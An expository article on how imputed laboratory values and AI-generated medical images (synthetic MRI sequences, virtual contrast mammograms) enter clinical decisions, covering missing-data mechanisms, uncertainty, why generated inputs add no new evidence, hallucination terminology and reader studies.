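# Imputed and generated inputs in high-stakes decisions: uncertainty, decision rules and human review

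## What imputed and generated inputs are and how they enter a decision

Many decision-support systems expect a fixed set of inputs, but real cases often lack some of them. A patient may have no recent kidney test, or a brain scan may stop before the last series of images. Software can fill these gaps. Statisticians have long estimated missing numbers from the available ones, and generative models now do the same for whole images and signals, such as a scan that was never taken. A doctor or a prediction model then works from the completed set. Missing inputs are common in medicine. Farhadizadeh, Weymann and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges and proposed solutions in modeling multimodal medical data*, reviewed 69 studies that combine several modalities (kinds of input, such as scans, laboratory results or genetic data) and found that 15 of them dealt with missing modalities.

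### A brain scan with a missing sequence

A brain MRI examination consists of several sequences, each sensitive to a different property of tissue. T1-weighted images show anatomy, T2-weighted and FLAIR images highlight fluid and swelling, and diffusion images show how freely water moves. For a contrast-enhanced T1 image, staff inject an agent that brightens areas where the blood-brain barrier has broken down. Baltruschat, Janbakhshi and Lenga (2024) point out in *BraSyn 2023 challenge* that programs that outline tumours typically need four sequences. Hospitals cannot always supply them. Bhattacharya, Singh and colleagues (2026) list the usual reasons in *GliomaINK*: patient motion, shortage of time, emergencies, metal artefacts, differing protocols and allergy to the contrast agent.

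In *Towards Personalized Multi-Modal MRI Synthesis across Heterogeneous Datasets*, Zhang, Zhuo and colleagues (2026) built a model that generates any of six MRI sequences from whichever ones exist. They tried it on 20 patients with glioma, a type of brain tumour. Two radiologists, who did not know which images were real, wrote reports on four versions of each examination. One version had six real sequences, and the others had three, two or one real sequence with the rest generated.

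One patient had a lesion in the left insula. From the real images, one radiologist measured it at 49 by 22 mm, noted blurred margins and small patches of marked enhancement, and suspected a grade III tumour. When three or two of the sequences were real, the same radiologist still wrote "diffuse glioma" but gave no grade. When only the T1 image was real, the radiologist measured the lesion at 36 by 19 mm, noted fairly clear margins and no definite enhancement, and diagnosed low-grade glioma.

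This result comes from one reader and one patient. The other radiologist called the tumour low-grade in all four versions, including the real one. Each patient had only one real version, so the study cannot separate the effect of the generated images from the variation that would occur if a radiologist read the same real scan twice. Zhang and colleagues report no systematic decline in diagnostic accuracy across the 20 patients. Still, the case shows how a generated image can enter a clinical judgement.

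An *observation* is a value, signal or image constrained by a measurement made on the case being decided. A *recovered input* is a value, signal or image that a rule or model produces in place of a missing measurement. *Imputation* means filling in a missing value from the observed values. *Cross-modal synthesis* means generating one modality from another, with each MRI sequence counted as a modality. The contrast scan generated from a patient's real T1 scan is a recovered input because nobody measured how the lesion took up the contrast agent.

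### Where the status of an input gets lost

First, some data are measured and some are missing. A model then produces the missing input, another model or a person reads it, and someone acts on the result. Early in this process, the software usually has a record of which inputs are real. Zhang and colleagues, for example, recorded six binary digits for each training case to mark which sequences existed, but nothing requires such a record to be kept with the images.

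The distinction between measured and generated inputs can be lost as soon as data passes from one model to the next. *Segmentation-Assisted Brain MRI Synthesis with Cross-Image Multi-Contrast Feature Memory Bank Retrieval Augmentation* (2026) tested a standard segmentation network, trained only on real MRI sequences, with generated sequences in place of missing ones. The tests covered all 14 combinations in which some but not all of four sequences are missing. A network trained this way gives a generated sequence the same weight it learned to give a real one. The same toolkit may handle both synthesis and segmentation. *BraTS orchestrator* (2025) offers seven segmentation tasks and two synthesis tasks, one of which replaces a tumour with generated healthy-looking tissue, so that a single image contains both measured and generated regions.

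Some designs merge the steps of generating missing inputs and making a decision. UniBrain, the system in *Unified Multimodal Model for Brain MRI Imputation and Understanding* (2026), generates the missing MRI sequences one at a time, adds each to the same running context as the real ones, and then writes its diagnosis. Its developers trained the model on its own generated images to make it more robust to errors that could build up along the way. This training may improve the diagnosis, but it does not show the reader which images were real.

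Written reports can also obscure which images were generated. The radiologist who saw one real sequence and five generated ones wrote that "post-contrast images" showed no definite enhancement. That wording is unavoidable in a blinded study, but in a patient's file, a surgeon would take it to mean that the patient had been injected with contrast and then scanned.

Even a "synthetic" label can omit what the generator received. The model of Bhattacharya and colleagues takes a real scan and a mask that marks the tumour and its parts. In several configurations, segmentation from partly generated scans matched or beat segmentation from entirely real ones. It is hard to credit the scans for this result, because the generator had already received the tumour's outline.

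Laboratory data pass through the same stages, but the imputation is harder to notice. Lübberstedt, Braitsch and colleagues (2026), in *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer*, predicted complications from 39 routine blood values in 3,905 patients. Laboratories had measured only 43.1% of the entries in the final dataset, and an imputation model filled in the rest. The measured share ranged from 86% for creatinine, a marker of kidney function, to about 12% for counts of the different white blood cells, but these columns look alike in the completed table.

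A system can also work without recovering the missing input. *A review of deep learning for brain tumor analysis in MRI* describes two such networks, one that processes each available sequence separately and pools the results, and another whose developers randomly replaced sequences with blank images during training.

### How much the measurement constrains the result

Recovered inputs differ in how much of the target someone actually measured.

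| Input | Measured part of the target | What the rule or model adds |
|---|---|---|
| Denoised scan | The whole image, with noise | A judgement about which variation is noise |
| Image reconstructed from sparse data | Part of the signal that the full image requires | The remaining signal, from what such images usually look like |
| Heart scan with a gap | The slices on either side of the gap | The slices in between |
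| Filled-in laboratory value | Nothing on that day, though often earlier results of the same test | The value |
| Cross-modal synthesis | Nothing | The entire image |

A denoised scan still counts as an observation here, because the scanner recorded that tissue with that sequence. Images reconstructed from sparse data are partly observed and partly inferred. So are the heart scans in Liu, Aung and colleagues (2026), *Exploiting Completeness Perception with Diffusion Transformer for Unified 3D MRI Synthesis*, where a model fills in consecutive missing slices and the neighbouring anatomy limits what those slices could plausibly show.

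Replacing a measurement is easy to mistake for cleaning it, because the output may look equally good. Baltruschat and colleagues generated contrast-enhanced scans from the other three sequences and reported that their model had "corrected the motion artifacts" in the real scan. The model had never received that scan, so the generated image, which was also too bright, lacked both the motion blur and any other information that only the real scan contained. A denoising program would have started from the blurred scan and kept whatever signal survived.

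### Three reasons for a gap

The *missingness pattern*, or mask, records which inputs are missing in a given case. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hossain and Milani (2025) write it as a table of ones and zeros beside the data and, following the statistician Donald Rubin, sort the causes of missing values into three mechanisms. Here o stands for the observed values, u for the missing ones and m for the mask.

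Data are *missing completely at random* when the chance of a gap does not depend on any of the values: P(m | o, u) = P(m). A scanner that breaks down halfway through an afternoon's appointments produces gaps of this kind.

Data are *missing at random* when the chance of a gap depends only on observed values: P(m | o, u) = P(m | o). Despite the name, the gap can be deliberate. For example, a doctor may skip a contrast scan because the patient's file lists an allergy to the agent. Among patients with the same entry in their files, whether the scan was skipped is unrelated to what it would have shown.

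Data are *missing not at random* when whether a value is missing depends on unobserved information, even after accounting for the observed values. For example, a general practitioner might judge a patient's heart risk to be low, not record that judgement, and order no cholesterol test. Patients without a result would then tend to have lower cholesterol than patients with one, even when their records otherwise match.

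Whether a value is missing at random depends on what else the record contains. If a doctor orders no test for inflammation because the patient has no fever, the test result is missing at random if the temperature is on file, and probably not missing at random if it is not. The observed data cannot settle which mechanism applies, because that would require the missing values.

The BraSyn challenge removed one of four sequences at random from each of 219 validation scans and 570 test scans, and Liu and colleagues also generated their incomplete cases at random. These benchmarks test the easiest case, in which the gaps do not depend on the patient. In practice, a sequence may be missing because the patient has an allergy, needs emergency care or is too ill to lie still. Hossain and Milani warn that when data are missing not at random, both accuracy and the reliability of stated uncertainty get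 worse unless the model explicitly represents why the data are missing.

### Why a test that nobody ordered is informative

Doctors order tests for reasons, so a missing result gives information about the patient, but what it implies varies from test to test. *A Wolf in Sheep’s Clothing*, an article on the reuse of laboratory data in research, gives two opposite examples. A missing result for C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation, most likely means a normal value, because the patient had no fever. A missing test for shingles antibodies most likely means an abnormal value, because the rash was obvious and needed no laboratory confirmation. *Informative missingness in electronic health record systems* makes the same point with cholesterol, since a patient without a measurement probably has a better outlook than a patient with one.

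Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, studied 272 common laboratory tests in 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals. For 233 of the tests, whether the test was ordered was associated with the odds of surviving three years. They compared the timing of the order with the result for 174 tests, and timing predicted survival better for 118 of them. *A New Insight Into Missing Data in Intensive Care Unit Patient Profiles* reports that indicators of which values are missing help to predict death, and that the indicators for the variables most often missing help most.

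Filling in the value can therefore do harm in two ways. If the system discards the mask, it loses the fact that the value was missing. The estimate may also be biased, because the imputation model learned from patients whose doctors did order the test, and those patients tend to be sicker. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) examined the records of 10,000 people who had received anaesthesia. Patients in the fourth class of a standard scale of physical health, where higher classes are worse, had 5.05 times as many days with laboratory results as patients in the first.

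The mask also needs careful interpretation, because a missing result doesn't always reflect a medical judgement. *Characterizing and Managing Missing Structured Data in Electronic Health Records* notes that patients also lack results because they received care elsewhere or had poor access to it. A model can also detect the doctor's suspicion instead of the disease. Lübberstedt and colleagues checked for this by leaving out complications that appeared soon after the blood tests, since those tests may have been part of the diagnostic work-up. Their predictions got worse for most of the eight groups of complications but stayed better than chance for all of them, even when complications from the first 180 days after the tests were left out.

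### The range of values a missing input could have

The observed inputs usually determine only a *conditional distribution* for the missing input, P(u | o, m), rather than its exact value. This distribution gives the plausible values of the missing input and their probabilities, given the observed values and the mask. When data are missing at random, the mask adds no information about u once o is known, so the distribution simplifies to P(u | o).

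Suppose that among patients whose other sequences look alike, 30% have a lesion that lights up with contrast (brightness 100) and 70% do not (brightness 0). The mean of the distribution is 30, a faint glow that no patient in the group has. The most likely value is 0, which is wrong for 30% of patients. A random draw gives 100 30% of the time, and each draw looks like a real patient's scan. But a single draw disagrees with the truth 42% of the time (2 × 0.3 × 0.7), more often than the most likely value does. It can err in either direction, showing enhancement that the patient lacks (a hallucination) or missing enhancement that is there (an omission). Draws are more useful as a set, which shows the 30/70 split that no single image can show.

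A generator's training determines which of these it produces. A network that minimises squared error moves towards the mean, and one that minimises absolute error moves towards the median. This averaging blurs images. Baltruschat and colleagues describe a remedy, adversarial training, in which a second network tries to tell generated images from real ones. The model of Bhattacharya and colleagues turns random noise into a scan in 20 steps. Different noise can give a different scan, so the model's output is closer to a draw. The sharpness of such an image comes from the method and does not show that the observed sequences determined the detail.

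Two kinds of uncertainty feed the spread. *Aleatoric* uncertainty is variation that remains even with unlimited training data, because patients with identical observed inputs differ in the missing one. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from the limits of the model: too few similar cases, or wrong assumptions. If θ stands for the model's parameters, Hossain and Milani obtain the distribution for one case by averaging P(u | o, θ) over all values of θ that fit the data. The variance then splits into two parts:

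Var(u | o) = average over θ of Var(u | o, θ) + variance over θ of Mean(u | o, θ)

In the lesion example, two models might fit the training data equally well but give different chances of enhancement, 10% and 50%. Their average is still 30%, and the total variance is 2,100, of which 1,700 is aleatoric and 400 comes from the disagreement between the models. More training cases could resolve the disagreement, but only further measurement of this patient can reduce the aleatoric part.

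That further measurement can be a scan other than the missing one, because aleatoric uncertainty is irreducible only for a given set of inputs. On a public glioma dataset, Zhang and colleagues generated contrast scans from T1 alone and then from T1, T2 and FLAIR together. The average peak signal-to-noise ratio, which measures pixel-by-pixel closeness to the real scan, rose from 26.85 to 28.13 decibels. The gain is modest, and an average over all pixels is weak evidence of whether a small lesion lights up.

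More training data will not always remove epistemic uncertainty. When values are missing not at random, a larger sample of tested patients makes estimates more precise for tested patients. The models may agree closely with one another and still be wrong about patients whose doctors saw no reason to test them.

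## Why a generated input is not new evidence about the case

A generated image may look like a test result, but it cannot tell a doctor which of the plausible values the patient really has.

In the earlier lesion example, 30% of patients with similar scans have a lesion that lights up with contrast. Suppose a generator has learned this proportion exactly and draws one contrast scan for each of 100 such patients. About 30 of the generated scans show a bright lesion. The draws do not depend on which patients actually have one, so only about 9 of those 30 patients do. Of the other 70 patients, about 21 have a bright lesion. The chance of having one is therefore 30% in both groups, the same as before the scans were generated. A real contrast scan would have shown which patients have a bright lesion.

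### The information argument

Let y be the outcome that matters, such as whether a tumour is high-grade. Let o be the observed inputs and g the generated one. The generator computes g from o and some random noise ε, so g = f(o, ε). Training on other patients has already fixed the function f, and the noise has no connection with this patient. Once o is known, only the noise can change g, so g has the same distribution whatever the outcome: P(g | o, y) = P(g | o). Bayes' rule then gives

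P(y | o, g) = P(g | o, y) × P(y | o) / P(g | o) = P(y | o)

A generator that uses no noise is a special case, because o then determines g completely.

This is closely related to the *data-processing inequality*, a basic result of information theory. Mutual information, written I(a; b), measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The inequality is that processing cannot increase mutual information, so I(y; g) ≤ I(y; o). Turgeman and Tirer (2025), in *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?*, similarly prove that, for classification into two groups, the best possible classifier for the processed data makes at least as many errors as the best possible classifier for the original data.

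The argument assumes that the generator receives nothing about the patient beyond o. This assumption would fail if the generator also received a tumour outline drawn on the missing scan, because the generated scan would then contain real information from the missing one. A subtler problem is that background data can be counted twice. *On Hallucinations in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Content for Nuclear Medicine Imaging* (Xia, Bayerlein and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that generates PET images of the brain from MRI, cognitive test scores and biomarkers of Alzheimer's disease. A doctor who treats such an image as independent support for a poor test score makes this mistake, because the score was one of the model's inputs.

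The reader must also have access to o. A doctor who sees only the generated scan learns something about the patient from it, but no more than the original scans could have shown. P(y | o) is the probability someone would reach by extracting everything relevant from o. Real doctors and models extract less, so generation can still help them.

### What generation can still add

Turgeman and Tirer show how processing can improve a classifier without adding information. They consider two groups of cases whose measurements overlap. The classifier estimates each group's average from training data and assigns each new case to the group with the nearer average. Before classifying, they discard some of the directions in which the groups do not differ, which removes noise from the estimated averages. When the groups have equal numbers of training cases, this lowers their approximation of the error rate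 for every finite training set.

The gain can be small, and it disappears as the training set grows, because the classifier approaches the best possible one. In one simulation with 10,000 training cases and weakly separated groups, reducing the number of dimensions from 2,000 to 1,000 lowered the error rate by about 6% of its value.

They also tested real image classifiers. They added noise to small labelled photographs, then cleaned them with a denoising network trained on 15,000 other images. Denoising reduced the classifier's errors, especially when the labelled training set was of intermediate size. The extra 15,000 images are one likely source of the gain, although a denoiser trained without clean images gave similar results.

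A generator trained on pairs of real scans can pass on regularities in the same way. It may have learned from thousands of patients how the texture of a T1 scan relates to enhancement after contrast. If a diagnostic model trained on a few hundred patients has not learned this, the generated scan gives it the benefit of the larger dataset.

Zhang, Kelkar and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of deep learning-based image super-resolution on binary signal detection*, found a similar limit in simulated medical images. They used a network to sharpen blurred images and trained other networks to detect clusters of microcalcifications, tiny calcium deposits that can accompany breast cancer. Sharpening cut the average squared error by more than two thirds. It helped detection networks trained on 5,000 to 20,000 images, but networks trained on 50,000 or more did no better with the sharpened images than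 with the blurred ones.

In a second task, networks had to distinguish two neighbouring points from a short line. A network that performed close to the theoretical optimum gained nothing from sharpening but did much better with real high-resolution images. The sharpened images scored well on standard measures of quality but lacked the detail the task required.

Generation can also put information into a form that is easier to read. Radiologists know what an enhancing tumour looks like on a contrast scan, but they have less practice at inferring enhancement from the other sequences. The next section covers reader studies of whether a generated scan helps them. Generation can also help software that requires a full set of inputs. Liu and colleagues kept one real MRI sequence, generated the other three, and gave all four to a program that outlines tumours. The generated sequences were still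 useful, but for every synthesis method tested, the outlines were less accurate than when three sequences were real and one was generated.

A generated scan draws on regularities learned from earlier patients and presents data the hospital already had in an easier form, so it adds no new measurement of this patient. If the true chance of enhancement given the real scans is 30%, a generated scan might help a reader who had guessed 10%, but it cannot justify moving from 30% to near certainty.

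### Scans are reconstructions too

One objection is that a generated scan is just another reconstruction, because no scan is a direct measurement. An MRI scanner records radio signals, and a computer reconstructs an image from them, sometimes using assumptions about what such images look like.

A measurement may determine only part of an image. If a scanner measures only the sum of two pixels, and that sum is 10, the true values could be, for example, (5, 5), (7, 3) or (2, 8). Every possible answer is (5, 5) plus a pair of the form (t, −t), so (7, 3) is (5, 5) + (2, −2). The measurement determines the (5, 5) part but not t, because adding t to one pixel and subtracting it from the other does not change the sum.

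Changes to an image that don't affect the measurement form the measurement's *null space*. To fill in that part of the image, software needs a *prior*, an assumption about what such images usually look like. Suppose the measurement gives only the sum of two pixels, which is 10. If the left pixel was usually 4 brighter than the right one in the training images, the software would return (7, 3). If the true values are (2, 8), both pixels are wrong by 5, but a check against the measurement would not reveal the error because both pairs add up to 10.

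Bhadra, Kelkar and colleagues (2020), in *On hallucinations in tomographic image reconstruction*, apply this split to whole images. Let x be the true image, x̂ the reconstructed image and d the measured data. H is the operation that turns an image into data, and H⁺ is its pseudoinverse, which turns data back into an image without filling in the null space. The measured part of x is H⁺Hx, and the null part is x − H⁺Hx. In practice, they also assign to the null part whatever the scanner measures so weakly that noise would swamp it. They then define two hallucination maps:

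- Measurement-space map: H⁺Hx̂ − H⁺d
- Null-space map: the null part of x̂ minus the null part of x, set to zero wherever the null part of x̂ is zero

The first map does not require the true image. If the software returned (7, 5), the sum would be 12 and the measured part would be (6, 6). The map would be (6, 6) − (5, 5) = (1, 1), which shows that the answer conflicts with the measurement. The second map requires the true image. For the answer (7, 3) and true values (2, 8), it is (2, −2) − (−3, 3) = (5, −5).

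An answer of (5, 5) would also be wrong, but Bhadra and colleagues would not call it a hallucination, because the software filled in nothing. Their maps isolate errors that come from the prior. In one of their examples, noise in the data produced the same false structure with every reconstruction method, and they did not count that as a hallucination either.

They tested the idea on simulated MRI data with two thirds of the measurements removed. One method used a neural network trained on 2,500 images of adult brains, and two others used no training images. The table gives each method's median similarity to the true image (1 is a perfect match) in the regions where its hallucinations were concentrated.

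| Test images | Trained network | Total-variation method | Untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult brains | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Children from an epilepsy surgery dataset | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.76 |

The learned prior helped with patients like those in the training set. With the children, most of the advantage disappeared, and in one example the trained network produced distinct false structures that the other methods did not. Each group had 69 test images. The children's scans also came from different scanners, so the study does not show how much of the drop was due to the children's anatomy.

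When the scanner collects a full set of data, the null space (the part of the image that the measurements do not determine) is small, so the prior has little to fill in. The null space grows when the scanner skips some of the data. In cross-modal synthesis, the whole target image lies in the null space, and the patient's other scans constrain it only through associations learned from other patients.

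In *HalluGen*, Kim, Tregidgo and colleagues (2025) make a similar distinction for image restoration in general. They call a hallucination *intrinsic* if it contradicts the measurement and *extrinsic* if it fits the measurement but is still wrong. Software can detect intrinsic hallucinations by checking the image against the data, but detecting extrinsic ones requires the true image or knowledge of the subject. For example, a generated contrast scan might conflict with the real T1 scan by showing a differently shaped skull, but a false bright lesion could fit the T1 scan.

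### The kinds of error

A prior can pull the image of an unusual patient towards the typical case, so that a lesion with an odd shape looks ordinary. It can also cause hallucinations or omissions, or shift the brightness of the whole image uniformly. The brightness shift matters most when doctors use brightness as a measurement, as they do in PET.

In the DREAM report, a position paper on AI-generated images in nuclear medicine, Xia and colleagues define terms for these errors. They use "hallucination" only for fabricated abnormalities or artefacts that look realistic. When no true image is available for comparison, they apply the term to structures that the measurement does not support. They call omissions and uniform bias "illusions", because the model has misinterpreted something real, and they call large, implausible errors "delusions".

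| Error | Example in a generated scan | Term used by Xia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Pull towards the typical case | An irregular lesion has the usual round shape | No separate term |
| Hallucination | A small, realistic lesion appears in healthy tissue | Hallucination |
| Omission | Normal tissue replaces a real lesion | Illusion |
| Uniform bias | The whole image is too bright | Illusion |
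| Implausible content | An extra organ appears | Delusion |

Other researchers use the terms differently. The null-space map of Bhadra and colleagues records both added and missing structures, so a study using their definition could report more hallucinations than one using the DREAM report's, even for the same images. The DREAM report is not entirely consistent. One of its examples of hallucination is a heart scan with "false-negative perfusion", where the generated image overestimates the tracer and so could hide a real defect. This looks more like an illusion under the report's own definition.

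Even with a shared definition, people may disagree about what they see. Kim and colleagues asked two experts to mark hallucinated regions in 50 images. The experts' agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.30 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Automatic quality scores were also unreliable. In examples from brain MRI and industrial inspection, three common scores were better for hallucinated images than for slightly blurred images with the correct content.

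The DREAM report distinguishes random errors from systematic ones, an idea it takes from research on language models. Random errors change when the model runs again with different noise, while systematic errors recur each time, perhaps because of flawed training data. Running the model several times can therefore expose random errors, but a lesion that appears in every run may still be false.

The report recommends averaging several outputs as one way to reduce hallucinations, but averaging has the same limitation. In the lesion example, it would also bring back the faint glow.

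### How training data can add or remove a tumour

In *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation*, Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018) gave an early demonstration of systematic error. They trained networks to turn FLAIR scans into T1 scans, some of them with a *distribution-matching loss*, a training objective that rewards outputs that look as if they came from a collection of real target images. A network trained this way can improve its score by removing tumours if the collection contains only healthy brains, or by adding them if every image in the collection contains a tumour.

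Cohen and colleagues used simulated brain scans, with 1,400 image slices for building the training sets and 300 for testing. They set the share of tumour images in the target collection at 11 levels from 0% to 100% and trained three kinds of model at each level, 33 in all. In place of a doctor, a separate classifier with 80% accuracy judged whether each generated scan contained a tumour.

The effect was strongest for CycleGAN, a method that learns from unpaired scans. As the share of tumour scans in the target collection rose, the classifier labelled a larger share of the generated scans as containing a tumour, even though the test patients were the same. A conditional adversarial network trained on pairs of scans of the same brain gave steadier results, but its pixel errors still varied with the mix of training images. A model that only minimised the absolute difference between pixels showed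 the least bias. It failed mainly when it was trained on scans without tumours and then used to translate scans with them.

The comparison was not entirely even, because the researchers changed only the target scans for CycleGAN, keeping the source scans half healthy and half tumour, but changed both sets together for the two paired methods. The researchers also call their most extreme example a caricature, since few developers would train a model only on healthy brains and then use it on cancer patients. Milder imbalances are more plausible. Xia and colleagues warn that if liver lesions are very common in the training data, a model may add them to patients who have none.

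CycleGAN has a safeguard against this, but it can fail. A second network has to recover the original scan from the generated one, which should make the first network less likely to discard information. But according to *Data synthesis and adversarial networks* (2021), a review of cancer imaging, the first network can learn to hide features of the original scan inside the generated one, so the second network can recover a tumour that a radiologist cannot see. The review found paired translation more stable, though probably not free of hallucinations.

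Cohen and colleagues advised against giving doctors translated images to interpret directly without proper tools to verify the translation. They did not object to using the images as extra training data for other models.

### When the observed scans say little about the target

Better training data cannot help if the observed scans contain no trace of what the doctor is looking for. PET and SPECT show how tissue functions, for example how much glucose it takes up, whereas CT and most MRI sequences show its structure. Xia and colleagues warn that function can become abnormal before the structure changes, or without any structural change. In such a patient, a PET image generated from an MRI scan would show the function that usually goes with that anatomy. It could look normal because the disease has not altered the anatomy.

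The DREAM report includes a generated PET image with falsely high glucose uptake in the temporoparietal region of the brain. Alzheimer's disease typically lowers uptake there, so such an error could hide the disease. Xia and colleagues consider cross-modal synthesis better suited to supporting roles, such as generating an approximate CT scan from MRI to correct a real PET scan for the radiation that the body absorbs. In that case, the PET scanner has still measured the patient's function, and the generated image only affects the correction.

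### A generated face in Minneapolis

The same problem arose outside medicine after a masked federal immigration agent shot and killed a woman in Minneapolis on 7 January 2026. Users of the social network X uploaded images of the agent and asked its chatbot, Grok, to remove the mask. Grok returned pictures of a man with his face uncovered. According to *Viral AI images spur false claims about ICE agent* (Tuquero, 2026), people had altered frames from a bystander's video in which the agent's face was covered throughout.

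The frame showed the man's clothing, build and surroundings but not the part of his face under the mask, so many different faces would have fitted the video equally well. Several generated versions circulated, including one in which he was smiling. Hany Farid, a specialist in digital images quoted in NPR's *AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent*, warned that such an image may be clear but "devoid of reality with respect to biometric identification".

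A name soon circulated with the pictures. NPR could not establish where the name came from, so it is not certain that the generated face led anyone to it. At least two men with that name, neither connected to the shooting, became targets of public anger. One of them resembled the man in the generated images. Meta removed his personal Facebook account and quickly rejected his appeal.

His resemblance to the picture was not evidence against him. A model can fill in a plausible face from what faces usually look like, but identifying someone depends on the details that set that person apart. Comparing the picture with photographs of possible suspects could not supply those details, even if one matched closely. Courts face a similar difficulty when a party offers AI-enhanced video as evidence.

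## What happens when readers use synthetic scans in place of real ones

Researchers can test whether a synthetic scan can replace a real one by having doctors diagnose the same patients from each and checking the diagnoses against biopsies or later follow-up. Many studies test only whether the two images look alike. Studies that measured diagnostic accuracy suggest that synthetic images work best when the real input already shows most of what the doctor needs.

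### Mammography with a synthetic contrast image

In contrast-enhanced mammography, staff inject an iodine-based agent and about two minutes later take a low-energy and a high-energy X-ray image of the breast. The low-energy image resembles an ordinary mammogram. Software uses the high-energy image to produce an iodine-enhanced image, in which tissue that has taken up the agent stands out. In *Generating synthetic CEM from low-energy images using deep learning*, Zormpas-Petridis, Kalantar and colleagues (2026) trained a network to produce the iodine-enhanced image from the low-energy one alone.

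They used a CycleGAN, but trained it on 390 matched pairs of images from 100 patients at a hospital in Rome. They tested it on 63 breasts from 40 other patients, and 37 of the breasts had a lesion. Three radiologists with two to six years of experience read each patient's real and synthetic images in separate sessions, at least two weeks apart, without seeing earlier scans or biopsy results.

| Average of three readers | Real images | Synthetic images |
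|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (share of lesions found) | 87.4% | 72.1% |
| Specificity (share of lesion-free breasts called clear) | 92.3% | 90.0% |
| Accuracy | 89.4% | 79.4% |

Together, the three readers made 111 judgements about breasts with a lesion. They missed the lesion 14 times on the real images and 31 times on the synthetic ones. Their false alarms rose only from 6 to 8 out of 78, which puts specificity on the synthetic images at 89.7%, slightly below the published average.

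The researchers asked the readers to report any false enhancement or artificial structures, and the readers reported none. The missed lesions were present in the synthetic images but faint, because the network made lesions slightly too dark and fatty tissue slightly too bright. At least one reader found every lesion on the synthetic images. In one case, all three readers missed a lesion on the real image and found it on the synthetic one.

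The study is too small to show how much sensitivity would fall elsewhere. Two of the three readers found 26 of 37 lesions with the synthetic images, which gives each a 95% confidence interval for sensitivity of about 54% to 83%. All three readers did worse with the synthetic images, but they read the same breasts, so their results are not three independent tests. Zormpas-Petridis and colleagues report no significance test for the fall in sensitivity. They also counted clearly benign findings as lesions, so the results do not show how many cancers the readers would miss.

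The hospital had taken the low-energy images after injecting the contrast agent. Radiologists generally treat these images as equivalent to ordinary mammograms, but the network is meant for women who have had no injection and still needs testing on them. The study compares synthetic images with real contrast images, but the radiologists never read the low-energy images alone, so it cannot show whether a synthetic image is better than no contrast image.

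The readers also graded how strongly normal breast tissue took up the agent. When the researchers sorted the grades into low and high, the readers were right 85.8% of the time on average with synthetic images. Answering "low" every time would have been right 92.5% of the time, because 37 of the 40 patients belonged in the low group.

### Why a missed lesion leaves no visible sign

A radiologist who sees a false lesion can look for it in another view, compare it with the patient's other scans or order a biopsy. When a synthetic scan omits a real lesion, the area usually looks like normal tissue, as most of any scan does, so the radiologist has no reason to check it. A lesion that is present but too faint to notice has the same effect. Asking readers to report hallucinations cannot reveal either problem, because readers can only report what they see.

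Readers may find a clean synthetic image reassuring. More than half of the real iodine-enhanced mammograms had a bright "halo" artefact at the edge of the breast, and none of the synthetic ones did. The contrast between fatty and glandular tissue also varied much less among synthetic images (a standard deviation of 0.05, against 0.24 for real images), which Zormpas-Petridis and colleagues regard as greater consistency. They measured this contrast in normal tissue, so the result does not show that the network flattened the lesions, but it is consistent with generators' frequent tendency to make images look more typical.

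The cost of omissions depends on what a clear result leads to. Suppose 10% of the women who have the scan have a lesion, and the readers' average error rates hold. After a clear reading of a real image, the chance that a woman has a lesion is

(0.10 × 0.126) / (0.10 × 0.126 + 0.90 × 0.923) ≈ 1.5%

With synthetic images, it is about 3.3%. Both numbers are low, so a doctor who saw only a run of clear results would struggle to notice the difference. Doctors would discover the missed lesions only through another test or when the disease progressed.

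### Virtual contrast in breast MRI

The mammography study left open whether a synthetic contrast image is better than none. Liebert, Schreiter and colleagues tested this in *Virtual contrast-enhanced maximum intensity projections from high-b-value diffusion-weighted breast MRI* (2025). They trained a network to generate contrast images from five unenhanced MRI images (one T1-weighted, one T2-weighted and three diffusion-weighted). Two experienced radiologists then read the scans of 76 women, 35 of whom had cancer, under three protocols: unenhanced scans alone, unenhanced scans plus the virtual contrast images, and real contrast images.

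| Average of two readers, all slices | Unenhanced | With virtual contrast | With real contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 88.6% | 91.4% | 94.3% |
| Specificity | 81.7% | 84.1% | 79.3% |
| Accuracy | 84.9% | 87.5% | 86.2% |

The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant. The sensitivities correspond to 62, 64 and 66 cancers found in 70 readings, so each differs from the next by two readings. One reader found 32 cancers with virtual contrast and 29 without it, while the other found 32 with it and 33 without. Liebert and colleagues conclude that virtual contrast did not improve diagnosis over the unenhanced protocol. This is unsurprising, because the network made the virtual images from scans the readers already had, without adding any new measurement.

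The virtual images may still have made the scans easier to interpret. Before going through the slices, the radiologists looked at a *maximum intensity projection*, a single flat image that keeps the brightest point along each line through the breast. At this stage, average accuracy was 67.1% without contrast, 73.7% with virtual contrast and 78.9% with real contrast. The only significant difference was between no contrast and real contrast, for one reader.

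When the two radiologists read all the slices, they also agreed more about how suspicious a lesion was with virtual contrast than without contrast. Cohen's kappa rose from 0.39 to 0.66, about the same as with real contrast (0.64). But higher agreement does not prove higher accuracy, since both readers could draw the same wrong conclusion from a misleading image.

Some virtual images were misleading. In one patient, the projection showed a lesion in the left breast, while the cancer was in the right. Real contrast would not have revealed this cancer either, because it did not take up the agent. In another patient, the virtual image showed several harmless cysts as enhancing lesions. The readers also judged that some cancers were not visible on the virtual projections. They could tell virtual images from real ones by their appearance, which may have influenced their scores.

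A network given less input made errors that were more basic. Osuala, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating dynamic tumor contrast enhancement in breast MRI*, generated contrast images from the unenhanced T1-weighted image alone. Of the six cases they illustrate, one had false enhancement in healthy areas and another had only partial enhancement of the tumour. In a third, the real contrast scan had dark areas inside the tumour, which suggested a core of dead tissue. That core was not clearly visible without contrast, and the network did not reproduce it. The synthetic image still showed where the tumour was, so it might help someone locate the tumour but not assess its interior.

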